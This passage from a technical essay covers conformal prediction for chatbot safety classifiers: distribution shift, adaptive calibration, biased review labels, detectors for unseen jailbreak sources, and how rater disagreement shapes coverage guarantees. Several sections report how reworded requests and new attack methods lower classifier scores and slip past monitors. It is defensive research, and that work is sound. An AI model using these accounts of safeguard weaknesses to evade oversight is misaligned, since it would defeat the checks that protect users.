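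Leong tried this with numerical representations of the texts taken from inside the safety classifiers. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated old texts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same minimum weight. This left the cut-offs unchanged without producing an error message. On texts from a later period, compressing the representations to 32 numbers per text raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one guard model and 20.5 for another. Leong did not check whether compression also worked for the other kinds of shift.

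The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same method when only the proportions of the classes change, with weights that depend on the label instead of the input. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows how to do this when the new texts are unlabelled. Suppose one pooled cut-off covers 92% of safe texts and 52% of harmful ones. With 5% of texts harmful, overall coverage is 90%. If the harmful share rises to 20%, coverage falls to 84%. Reweighting gives each harmful calibration example a weight of 4 (0.20/0.05) and each safe one a weight of 0.84 (0.80/0.95).

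The classifier's flag rate gives an estimate of the new proportion of harmful texts. If the classifier flags 80% of harmful texts and 10% of safe ones, and it now flags 24% of all texts, the estimated proportion is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%.

Separate cut-offs for harmful and safe texts need no correction for this kind of shift, since *t*<sub>h</sub> depends only on how harmful texts score. If harmful texts rise from 5% to 20% of the traffic, their coverage stays at 90%, but the number wrongly given {safe} rises from 50 to 200 in every 10,000 texts overall.

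Neither kind of reweighting helps when people reword harmful requests to get lower scores. The scores of harmful texts change as well as the class proportions, and the new wordings may be unlike anything in the calibration set. A policy change also violates the assumptions, because the same text now has a different correct label. Reweighting would not help in Hu and Su's experiment either. The questions were the same before and after the pressure and only the models' scores changed, so weights based on the questions would all equal 1.

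### Small departures from exchangeability

A company that can't say what kind of shift it faces may still believe that the shift is small. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a guarantee for this situation that weakens gradually as the data depart from exchangeability. In the form given by *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), it is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ *w̃*<sub>i</sub> *d*<sub>i</sub>, where *w̃*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>i</sub> / (1 + Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>).

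The user chooses a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance. The distance *d*<sub>i</sub> measures how much the distribution of the data would change if example *i* and the new text swapped places. It is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1. If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves their distribution unchanged, so every *d*<sub>i</sub> is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds.

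Suppose 100 of the 199 calibration examples are recent, with a distance of 0.02, and the other 99 are a year old, with a distance of 0.20. With equal weights, the possible loss is (100 × 0.02 + 99 × 0.20) / 200, or about 0.11, so a target of 90% becomes a guarantee of 79%. If the old examples get a weight of 0.1, the possible loss falls to about 0.04 and the guarantee rises to 86%. The cut-off then depends mostly on the 100 recent examples, which makes it less precise.

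This supports the common practice of favouring recent data, but a company can't use the guarantee to work out its coverage, because nobody knows the distances. For the shift that reduced coverage of harmful texts from 90% to 65%, the distances must have averaged at least 0.25, but the company could work that out only after labelling enough new texts to measure the coverage directly. For attacks with nothing in common with the calibration examples, the distances are close to 1 and the guarantee ensures no coverage.

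### Adjusting α as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target α fixed but compute each set with a working level α<sub>t</sub>, which they update after every prediction:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − miss<sub>t</sub>).

Here miss<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the set lacked the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.10, γ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.10, a miss changes the level by 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = −0.045, to 0.055, which loosens the threshold for including a label in the next set. A hit instead changes the level by 0.05 × 0.10 = +0.005, to 0.105. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady only if one set in ten lacks the correct label. If a shift raises the miss rate to 35%, the level falls by an average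 of 0.0125 per text at first, and it keeps falling until the sets have grown enough to bring the miss rate back to 10%.

Over *T* predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>) + γ) / (γ*T*),

whatever the data do. The proof is short. If α<sub>t</sub> falls below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss, so the level goes back up. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level comes back down. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update adds γ(α − miss<sub>t</sub>), so a persistent excess of misses or hits would eventually push the level outside those limits. With γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/*T*, which is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions.

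Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step, γ = 0.005, because large steps make the sets swing between too big and too small. The bound is then about 18 points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. They tested the method on forecasts of the size of daily share price fluctuations. A fixed α failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version kept its two-year average coverage close to 90%.

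The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which nobody knows beforehand. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, adds that much of the original theory beyond the long-run bound assumes that the prediction model and reference scores stay fixed, although one would want to update both when the data shift.

The bound also applies only to the long-run average, so if all texts share one working level, the misses could again be concentrated among the harmful ones. A company could keep a separate level for harmful texts and update it only when one arrives, but the bound would then tighten more slowly. With γ = 0.05, if 500 of the first 10,000 texts were harmful, the bound for harmful texts would be 3.8 points.

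### Labels from reviewers are a biased sample

The update requires the correct label after every prediction. Someone forecasting share prices gets it the next day, but a moderation system usually gets labels only for the texts it escalates. Someone who received an answer to a harmful request has no reason to report it.

If adaptive conformal inference updates only on labels from reviewed two-label sets, it moves α<sub>t</sub> in the wrong direction. These sets contain both possible labels, so every review counts as a hit and raises α<sub>t</sub> by 0.005. After ten reviews, α<sub>t</sub> has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, and question 5 in the chemicals series gets {harmful} instead of both labels. The range of requests that get both labels keeps shrinking, even if the classifier is missing more harmful requests than before.

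Sending empty sets to review as well doesn't solve the problem. Empty sets always count as misses and two-label sets never do, so α<sub>t</sub> rises while there are two-label sets and falls while there are empty ones. It settles near the level where there are neither, so hardly anything goes to review. That level depends on how accurate the classifier is, not on the coverage the company chose.

Recalibrating on reviewed texts has a similar flaw. With cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.62, reviewers see only harmful texts that score between those values. If the scores are evenly spread, a new *t*<sub>h</sub> that leaves 10% of them below it is about 0.33, up from 0.30. The sample is missing the harmful requests that now score 0.1, which are the reason for recalibrating.

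### Querying at random

The bias disappears if the system picks some texts for labelling without regard to their scores. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. For each request, their system either outputs a prediction set or obtains the correct label, never both, so it cannot directly check whether any of its sets contains the correct label.

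The sets depend on a margin *m*. A label is in the set if its probability is within *m* of the most likely label's probability, so a margin of 0 gives one label (barring ties) and a margin of 1 gives all of them. With a small fixed probability, the system asks for the request's label. Every margin that would have put that label in the set gets credit. Narrow margins get more credit than wide ones, down to a user-chosen minimum of β. If the system asks for labels on 5% of requests, each label stands in for about 20 requests. For all other requests, the system picks a margin at random, strongly favouring those with the most credit so far.

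Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled requests to chatbots, using 14 categories, one of them safe. Their classifier, DistilBERT, was trained only on plainly worded requests. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 78.5% for plain requests and 59.1% for requests reworded to get past a safeguard. They then ran the method on 8,584 plain requests and, separately, on 6,404 reworded ones, querying about 5% of each.

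The guarantee at this length is loose. If the system queries a share *T*<sup>−1/3</sup> of *T* requests and chooses between *M* margins, its expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln *M*) + 1) / *T*<sup>1/3</sup>.

With 8,584 requests and 32 margins, the loss is (2 × 1.86 + 1) / 20.5, or about 0.23, so the guaranteed coverage is about β − 0.23. Since β can't exceed 1, the method can't guarantee more than 77% coverage. Reducing the loss to 0.05 would take about 840,000 requests. Only about 0.05 of the 0.23 comes from the formula counting every query as a failure to cover.

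On the reworded requests, with β = 0.75 and 64 margins, coverage was much higher than guaranteed: the sets contained the correct category 72% of the time, compared with a guaranteed minimum of about 48%. They held three of the 14 categories on average. With eight margins, coverage was 78%, but the sets held almost six categories. Adaptive conformal inference, which used the label of every request, produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but Skalse and colleagues call the difference surprisingly small given that their method used about one label in 20.

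In this experiment, only sets that contain "safe" and at least one category of harm correspond to {safe, harmful}, the borderline case. A set of two harm categories can be just as large, but it excludes "safe" and leaves only the kind of harm uncertain. Average set size doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of set, so the results don't show how many requests would have gone to review as possibly harmless.

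Two of the method's assumptions are hard to meet for a chatbot. The first is that the sequence of requests is fixed in advance. The requests can be arbitrarily hostile, but attackers can't change their approach after seeing which ones get through, as real attackers do. The second is that each label arrives before the next request. Skalse and colleagues show how to handle delays by running several copies of the method in turn, but this loosens the guarantee. If a label can take as long as eight requests to arrive, the loss doubles from 0.23 to 0.46. Human reviewers on a busy service would take far longer than that.

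### How many new labels an unknown shift requires

Reviewers who label randomly chosen texts spend most of their time on harmless ones, so it would be better to manage without new labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that this is impossible in general, because even unlimited unlabelled texts, together with all the old labelled ones, don't determine the right cut-off for each class.

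The argument compares two situations with identical texts and scores but different true labels. Suppose new slang appears in requests that score about 0.1. In one situation the slang is harmless banter, and in the other it is a way of asking for something harmful. To cover harmful requests in the second situation, the predictor has to include "harmful" in the sets for many of these texts, but in the first that only creates unnecessary reviews. A method without new labels can't distinguish the two situations, so it either risks poor coverage or produces larger sets than necessary. The result doesn't apply if the company knows that only the mix of inputs or only the class proportions have changed, because that knowledge rules out one of the situations.

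With new labels, the remedy is to compute the cut-offs afresh. Han and colleagues want cut-offs that reach the target for every class at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For *K* classes, this requires at least

ln(δ / 2*K*) / ln(1 − α)

labelled examples of each class, rounded up. For two classes, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, that makes 42 harmful texts and 42 safe ones.

With the minimum of 42 harmful examples, *t*<sub>h</sub> has to be the lowest of their scores, which makes the result very cautious. More labels allow a less extreme cut-off, and halving the permitted error in its position takes roughly four times as many labels. If 5% of traffic is harmful, finding 42 harmful texts by random sampling takes about 840 labels on average. Picking texts with high scores would find them faster but would bring back the bias of the reviewed sample.

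Without new labels, it is hard to predict how badly the old cut-offs will do. Han and colleagues measured this on images and on recordings of people's movements, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Change from calibration to use | Classes | Average coverage, one cut-off | Worst class, one cut-off | Worst class, separate cut-offs | Average set size, one cut-off → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
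| New people performing the same actions | 60 | 88% | 70% | 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Another collection, with a different sensor | 5 | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% | 19% | 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% | 46% | 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

In the clip-art row, average coverage was well above the target, but coverage for one class was 19%. Separate cut-offs from the old data mostly fixed this, but they made almost no difference after the change of sensor. Han and colleagues found nothing in the old cut-offs that predicted which result would occur.

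### Auditing the old classifier

New cut-offs do not change the scores. If a kind of harmful request now scores 0.05, the only way to cover it is to lower *t*<sub>h</sub> to 0.05, and many harmless texts with similar scores then get both labels. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the new labels to improve the scores instead.

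They split the new labelled examples in two and train an audit model on the first part. This model estimates the probability *r* that the old classifier's verdict on an item is right. It can use the item itself, the old classifier's confidence, and the item's distance from the old training data. With two classes, the new harm score is *r* if the old verdict is "harmful" and 1 − *r* if it is "safe". For example, a request in unfamiliar slang might have an old harm score of 0.05 and so the verdict "safe". If the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this verdict is right, the new harm score is 0.40. They use the second part to set cut-offs for the new scores.

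Calibrating on new labels restores average coverage with or without the audit model, but the audit model changes which items get the larger sets. Zhou and colleagues tested this on microscope images with and without tumours. The old classifier had learned from one hospital's images, and 10% of the new images came from another hospital. With between 200 and 2,000 new labels, every method had 90% average coverage, but ordinary conformal prediction fell below 90% on the images where the old classifier was unreliable. The audited versions improved coverage on those images with about the same average set size. Retraining the classifier on the new labels produced larger sets that did not separate reliable images from unreliable ones.

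The method depends on the quality of the audit model, which may be poor when labels are scarce, and splitting the labels makes them scarcer. For chatbot requests, the new labels would also have to include enough examples of the attacks that get low scores, because an audit model can't learn that the verdict "safe" is unreliable for a kind of request that is missing from its labelled data.

### Detecting a new source of attacks

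A company also has to know when to collect new labels, because attack methods change often and a guarantee calibrated on known attacks may not hold for new ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested their conversation monitor, Conf-Guard, on kinds of attack they had left out of its calibration, it often met its target but sometimes missed it.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use conformal p-values to recognise a new attack method from a run of prompts. Their detector, Persist-3, starts from the chatbot's internal representation of each prompt and works in four steps:

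1. For every known attack method, compute a p-value that shows how typical the prompt is of that method.
2. Average −ln(p-value) over the last ten prompts, separately for each known method. If the prompts do come from a method, the average for it is about 1, and it is higher if they don't.
3. Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the known method that fits best.
4. Raise an alarm if this number stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

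With the lowest average, an alarm means that no known method fits the recent prompts, much as an empty set means that no label fits a text. Attackers can also switch from one known method to another without causing many alarms.

Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 with four older chatbots and eleven attack methods, treating each method in turn as the unknown one. Each run had 1,000 prompts, and the last 500 used the unknown method. Persist-3 detected it in 45.8% of runs. A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole run, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 runs that used a single known method, and switches between known methods set off an alarm in fewer than 1% of runs.

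The methods the detector missed mostly resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known method. Existing defences may still fail to recognise a missed method, because the detector measures resemblance in the chatbot's internal representation, and a harm classifier could score the method's prompts quite differently from those of the known method.

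Once the alarm goes off, the system escalates every later prompt in the run. Qian and colleagues estimated the benefit by replaying recorded attacks and assuming that escalation prevents the harmful reply. One existing guardrail stopped 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. It stopped 47.1% with Persist-3 added and 49.7% with the second detector. A weaker guardrail stopped 30.4% alone, 37.4% with Persist-3, and 40.0% with the second detector. The detectors escalated an extra 8% to 16% of prompts, and each hundred extra escalations stopped five to eight more attacks.

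These runs contained only attack prompts. On ordinary traffic, another system would first have to separate the attacks from everything else, and it could miss a new method for the same reason the harm classifier does. An alarm also doesn't change the cut-offs, so to restore coverage, the company would still have to label prompts from the new source and recalibrate. Qian and colleagues did not test this step.

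## Whose label the set is guaranteed to contain

The "correct label" in the coverage guarantee is the label that the calibration procedure would have given the new text. If a company takes its calibration labels from majority votes among paid raters, a set with 90% coverage contains the label that a majority of such raters would choose 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't apply to the label that any one rater or the policy's writers would choose, and it holds even if the majority is wrong.

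A different rule for combining annotators' votes gives a different guarantee. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, by David Stutz and colleagues, lists the rules behind several well-known datasets. Among image datasets, ImageNet uses majority votes, while COCO records a type of object as present if any one of eight annotators marked it. Several editions of a text-comprehension challenge excluded items on which annotators disagreed. Under COCO's rule, a text would count as harmful if even one annotator marked it harmful, and a predictor calibrated on such labels would probably put "harmful" in many more sets.

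### What a majority vote removes

Suppose 20 raters read question 5 in the household-chemicals series, about how long a person could breathe the fumes, and 11 of them call it harmful. The question enters the calibration set as "harmful", just as question 7 does after a unanimous vote. If the predictor later outputs {harmful} for a similar question, that prediction set counts as correct, even though 45% of the raters would disagree with it.

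A simplified calibration set of 1,000 texts shows how majority labels affect the cut-off. The raters agree unanimously on 700 texts and split 55/45 in favour of "harmful" on the other 300. An ideal classifier gives each text a harm score equal to the share of raters who chose "harmful", which is 0 or 1 for the agreed texts and 0.55 for the disputed ones. With α = 0.10, the pooled cut-off is the 901st smallest nonconformity score. Under majority labels, the nonconformity score is 0 for the agreed texts and 0.45 for the disputed ones, so the cut-off is 0.45. For a disputed text, "safe" would score 0.55, which is above the cut-off, so the set is {harmful}.

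These sets contain the majority label 100% of the time, but a randomly chosen rater's verdict only 86.5% of the time. Stutz and colleagues call the first figure voted coverage and the second aggregated coverage. Aggregated coverage is lower because the sets always contain the rater's verdict for the 70% of texts on which raters agree, but only 55% of the time for the other 30%.

The difference could be larger on real comments. In the part of Civil Comments that Villate-Castillo and colleagues used, between 20% and 40% of raters dissented from the majority on most comments. Their sets had 90% voted coverage, and by the earlier estimate about 29% contained both labels. That leaves 61% with only the majority label and 10% with only the minority one. If the minority averaged 25% of raters on those comments, aggregated coverage would be 0.29 + 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or about 77%.

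### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Stutz and colleagues propose calibrating on the raters' full range of verdicts. Their method, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. For each of the *n* calibration texts, turn the raters' verdicts into a probability for each label. For question 5, these are 0.55 for "harmful" and 0.45 for "safe".
2. Draw *m* labels at random for each text, using those probabilities. Ten draws for question 5 might produce six "harmful" and four "safe".
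3. Work out a nonconformity score for every draw. Question 5 has a harm score of 0.51, so each "harmful" draw scores 0.49 and each "safe" draw scores 0.51.
4. Sort all *m* × *n* scores and take the one at rank ⌈*m*(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off. With 199 texts, ten draws each and α = 0.10, this is the 1,800th of 1,990 scores.
5. Build the sets for new texts in the usual way.

In the example with 300 disputed texts, drawing one label per text gives about 135 of them the label "safe", each with a nonconformity score of 0.55. Only about 865 scores are now 0.45 or lower, so the 901st smallest is 0.55. The disputed texts get both labels and the agreed ones keep a single label, although the classifier and α haven't changed.

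Drawn labels can also keep two-label sets from disappearing as a classifier improves. In the example, even the best possible classifier gets 13.5% of the draws wrong, because it can't predict which rater's verdict will be drawn. If dissenting votes make up more than α of all draws, some texts must get both labels.

Coverage is still an average, so the predictor can leave out the minority's verdict on every disputed text if such texts are rare enough. If only 100 of the 1,000 texts were disputed, dissenting votes would make up 4.5% of the draws. The cut-off would go back to 0.45, and the disputed texts would get {harmful} again.

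The guarantee depends on how many labels are drawn per text. With one draw, the method is ordinary conformal prediction on randomly drawn labels, so aggregated coverage is at least 1 − α. The cut-off then depends partly on which labels happen to be drawn, especially in a small calibration set. Drawing *m* labels per text makes the cut-off vary less but breaks exchangeability, because each calibration text appears *m* times and the new text only once.

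For two or more draws, Stutz and colleagues prove coverage of only 1 − 2α. They treat each round of draws as a separate conformal predictor with its own p-value and show that the method is equivalent to averaging these p-values. When p-values depend on one another, their average can fall to α or below with probability up to 2α. At α = 0.10, the guarantee is therefore 80%, although average coverage in their experiments stayed close to 1 − α. A more elaborate version uses part of the calibration set to measure how the averages are distributed. If the calibration texts are independent, it guarantees coverage of (1 − α)(1 − δ), where the user chooses δ. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, that is 89.1%.

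### A test on skin conditions

Stutz and colleagues tried the method on 1,949 dermatology cases, each with up to six photographs and 419 possible conditions. The dermatologists who labelled the cases often disagreed, and each could give a ranked list of plausible conditions. A condition received a weight of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and so on, and the weights were scaled to add up to 1. For example, if one dermatologist lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets a weight of 1 and psoriasis 1.5, so the label distribution is 40% eczema and 60% psoriasis.

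They first calibrated an ordinary conformal predictor on the highest-weighted condition in each case, targeting 73% coverage. Coverage was only 62% when measured against the full label distributions. Monte Carlo conformal prediction with ten draws per case raised it to 73% on average, but the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The larger sets can matter to patients, since in one ambiguous case the ordinary predictor left out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that the experts had included.

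A harm classifier's sets can grow only from one label to two, so higher aggregated coverage means more reviews. If a quarter of raters dissented on every text, even a classifier that always predicted the majority label would have to give both labels to at least 60% of texts to reach 90% coverage, because dissent on the other 40% would already produce the maximum 10% error rate (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10).

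Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, also got large sets when they used conformal prediction with language models that review research papers. They used the Monte Carlo version wherever papers had several reviewers' scores. With α = 0.05, the sets for one conference's papers contained 64% of the possible scores on average. Their score predictor was right only about a third of the time, so weak predictions, and not just disagreement between reviewers, may have enlarged the sets. They urge researchers to collect several labels per item, which existing datasets often lack.

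### Predicting how raters would divide

The set {safe, harmful} can mean that people disagree about a text or that the classifier can't interpret it. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) separate these cases by predicting a set of label distributions instead of a set of labels. With two labels, each distribution is a single number, the share of raters who would answer "harmful", so the predicted set can be an interval of such shares.

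In the simplest version, a model predicts the rater share, and the nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted share and the actual one. If the model predicts 0.55 and the cut-off is 0.15, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.70. Every interval has the same width unless it would extend past 0 or 1. In another version, the model also predicts how uncertain its estimate is, so the widths vary. An interval of 0.45 to 0.60 means that raters would probably be divided, while one of 0.05 to 0.95 means that the prediction is too uncertain to indicate how they would respond.

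Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 raters had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. On average, the sets contained the actual distribution of the raters' judgments at least as often as the target required.

Few datasets have 100 raters per item. If 55% of all potential raters would call a text harmful, the share among ten raters is typically off by about 16 percentage points, and the share among 100 by about 5. The guarantee applies to the measured share, not the underlying one. Javanmardi and colleagues expect the sets to usually contain the underlying distribution too, because noisy calibration data tend to make the sets larger. This held in almost all of their simulations, even with one rater per item, and more raters made the sets smaller.

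Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, turn such a region back into a set of labels by taking the smallest set whose total probability is at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the region. With δ = 0.10, if the probability of "harmful" ranges from 0.92 to 0.99, the set is {harmful}, because at least 92% of raters would choose that label. If it ranges from 0.40 to 0.70, the set contains both labels. A company can choose δ as the largest minority it is willing to overrule. The final set contains the label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 81% if α and δ are both 0.10.

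The same paper splits a text's uncertainty into two parts using entropy, which for two labels is 0 when raters are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. The lowest entropy in the region measures ambiguity in the labels, and the gap between the lowest and highest measures uncertainty from lack of knowledge. For the interval from 0.40 to 0.70, ambiguity is 0.88 and lack of knowledge is 0.12, compared with 0.14 and 0.86 for an interval from 0.02 to 0.98. A company might send a text with the first interval to a policy specialist and collect more training data on texts like the second. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether uncertainty divides into two parts that add up to the total.

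The intervals have to be fairly narrow to be useful, and those for toxic comments may be too wide. Villate-Castillo and colleagues computed intervals for rater disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those with about 90% coverage, the narrowest kind averaged 0.63 wide. An interval that wide can include both near-agreement and a sharp split.

### Do two-label sets find the disputed texts?

Villate-Castillo and colleagues also measured whether the comments with two-label sets were the ones raters had disagreed about. The correlation was about 0.28 with a pooled cut-off and between 0.24 and 0.25 with separate cut-offs. If 29% of comments got both labels, a correlation of 0.28 means that these comments were on average about 0.6 standard deviations more disputed than the others, so the two groups overlap heavily in how disputed their comments were. The two-label sets could include at most about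 45% of the comments the study counted as disputed. Flags from a model trained to predict disagreement had higher correlations, up to 0.47.

The choice of comments may have lowered all these figures, because raters were close to unanimous on relatively few of them, and a correlation is usually weaker when one of the quantities varies little. The sets were also based on majority labels. Monte Carlo calibration might have widened the band of scores that get both labels, but it wouldn't have changed the scores. A disputed comment that a classifier is confident about stays near the end of the ranking whichever labels the company calibrates on.

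Yadav found this problem in a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The study used 142,658 Civil Comments texts, with extra comments from the disputed middle range. Yadav ranked the comments by how close the model's harm score was to 0.5 and compared this with a ranking by rater disagreement. The two rankings were almost unrelated (Spearman correlation −0.04). The model scored several disputed texts at 0.96, including the sarcastic comment about women.

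A different signal from the same model worked much better. Yadav asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. Yadav calculated the entropy of each answer, which is highest at a probability of 0.5, and averaged the six values. This "spread" had a correlation of 0.60 with rater disagreement. The model can give a comment a high overall probability of being toxic but probabilities near 0.5 of being an insult or an attack on identity, and raters often disagreed about such comments.

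The results depended on the choice of questions. When Yadav used three questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets, the spread ranked a highly disputed comment above a less disputed one only 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. With any three of the original six questions, it did so at least 67% of the time. On 7,599 comments from a hate speech dataset, even the original questions performed close to chance. Yadav's explanation is that the questions have to match what people disagree about, which differs between toxicity and hate speech.

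Specialist toxicity models didn't need the extra questions. The table compares the two signals on 435 comments, using the same measure.

| Model | Closeness of the harm score to 0.5 | Spread over narrower questions |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general model | 56% | 61% |
| Perspective API | 75% | 68% |
| Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments | 77% | 74% |

The commercial model gained much less from the spread here than on the full collection, where the figures were 46% and 75%. Perspective API's training data also included Civil Comments, so both specialist models might do worse on comments they weren't trained on.

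Yadav tested confidence signals, not conformal sets, but the result for closeness to 0.5 largely applies to sets built with a pooled cut-off, because they give both labels to the texts scoring closest to 0.5. Two-label sets from the commercial model would therefore probably find disputed comments about as well as random selection, and changing α would not help much. Two-label sets based on Perspective API's scores should do considerably better.

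Yadav did not test whether separate cut-offs would change the result, but they could, because they can move the band away from 0.5. On ordinary traffic, when the commercial model scored a comment at about 0.97, only 49% of raters on average called it toxic. Many comments with such scores must therefore have the majority label "not toxic". These comments would raise *t*<sub>s</sub>, the highest score at which "safe" stays in the set, and could bring some of the disputed comments into the band.

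Finding disputed texts is also a different aim from avoiding serious mistakes. Yadav's calculation assigned a penalty of 5 to a missed harm, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. If raters are evenly split on a comment, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing it gives no advantage. Averaged over all possible amounts of review, the penalty was 0.546 when comments were selected for review at random, 0.542 when they were selected by the spread and 0.504 when they were selected by closeness to 0.5.

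The advantage of choosing comments with scores close to 0.5 was partly a coincidence. A score of 0.5 from this model corresponded to a rater share of about 0.24, which is near 0.17, the share above which removing a comment has a lower expected loss than leaving it up. After Yadav corrected the scores to match the rater shares, choosing the comments closest to 0.5 was slightly worse than choosing at random.

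### Careless raters and missing context

All these comparisons treat disagreement between raters as a fact about the text. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can also come from sloppy work, unclear instructions or missing information. Since the Civil Comments raters saw each comment on its own, they would have had to guess whether "What a brilliant idea" was praise or sarcasm. Yadav notes that the rater shares can't separate subtle cases from cases where some raters made a mistake.

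Monte Carlo calibration counts careless votes the same as careful ones. If raters click the wrong button 5% of the time on clear texts, about 5% of the drawn labels for those texts are wrong, and no classifier can predict which ones. At α = 0.10, these wrong labels use up half of the permitted errors. At α = 0.04, some clear texts would have to get both labels. A majority vote among 15 such raters would remove nearly all the wrong labels, which is a good reason to use majority labels when texts are clear and raters are unreliable.

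Using more raters and choosing them better also reduces the problem. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends at least 12 to 15 raters per item, with varied backgrounds, because measured disagreement rarely changes much beyond that number. With three raters, a text that only 10% of people find harmful still gets at least one "harmful" vote 27% of the time, which makes it look as if a third of people or more object to it. With 15 raters, the measured share is typically within about 0.08 of the true 10%. For a text that splits people 55/45, the typical error is still about 0.13, so 15 raters can't reliably distinguish it from one that splits them 70/30. At 15 raters per text, even a small calibration set of 199 texts would require 2,985 judgements.

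Extra raters average out individual slips but not a problem that affects all of them. If nobody sees the earlier comment, 15 raters have to guess just as three would. To fix this, the company would have to show them the conversation or rewrite the instructions. Stutz and colleagues point to research on disagreement that more annotations would probably not reduce. A company can check for such disagreement by giving raters the missing context and asking them to judge the same texts again. If they are still divided, carelessness and missing context become less likely explanations.

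The choice of raters also determines whose labels the guarantee covers. A more varied group might call question 5 harmful 40% of the time instead of 55%, which would make its majority label "safe". Villate-Castillo and colleagues think people who know the moderation policy should make the final judgement. A company that agrees could have its own moderators label the calibration set. Its prediction sets would then contain the moderators' label at the chosen rate, but they could contain the label its users would give much less often.

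## What a borderline case is

Giving raters the missing context ends some of their disagreements, but perhaps not all. Philosophers distinguish relative borderline cases, which are doubtful only to someone using a particular method of inquiry, from absolute ones, which no method could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the distinction from Roy Sorensen and illustrates it with a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother can't tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index. If she is still unsure, she can try a weight-for-height chart. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if it would still be unclear whether he is obese after every possible test.

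### Doubts that inquiry could settle

A rater who sees only question 5 in the household-chemicals series, about how long a person could breathe the fumes, may be unable to classify it, but the rest of the conversation could help. The question is safe if the previous message says that a child has just mixed two cleaners, and harmful if that message threatens a flatmate. So far the case is only relatively borderline, meaning borderline given what the rater has seen.

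Suppose the rater knows everything about the asker. He is a tenant who slightly resents his flatmate but is mostly curious, would almost certainly do nothing with the answer, and could find a rough figure in a library. Two raters who knew all this might still disagree about the label, with no facts left to look up, so this may be an absolute borderline case. Charles Sanders Peirce described this kind of doubt in a 1902 dictionary entry. It arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the interpreter is ignorant. English speakers have firm habits for labelling threats and questions about storing bleach, but perhaps none that cover the tenant's question.

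A borderline case is different from a case where we don't know the rule. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, compares "tall" with a basketball team's height requirement that we happen not to know. Nobody can look up where "tall" begins in the way that we could ask the club for its requirement.

A company can write a rule that counts every question about exposure times as harmful. The rule gives moderators an answer by changing what "harmful" means, so it doesn't show whether question 5 was harmful in the old sense. The Stanford entry credits Asgeirsson with a related point about courts. A judge is no better than anyone else at telling whether a borderline case *is* drunk driving, but may be better at deciding whether it should count as drunk driving, because the judge knows what the legislature wanted. Experienced moderators may be in the same position with a content policy.

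Some philosophers distrust the idea of an unanswerable case. A snake's tail begins where its ribs stop, for example, even though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question without an answer. Israel Scheffler concluded that inquirers should never give up looking for an answer. This applies to raters too, because a rater who decides that question 5 has no answer may not read the rest of the conversation.

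### The sorites argument

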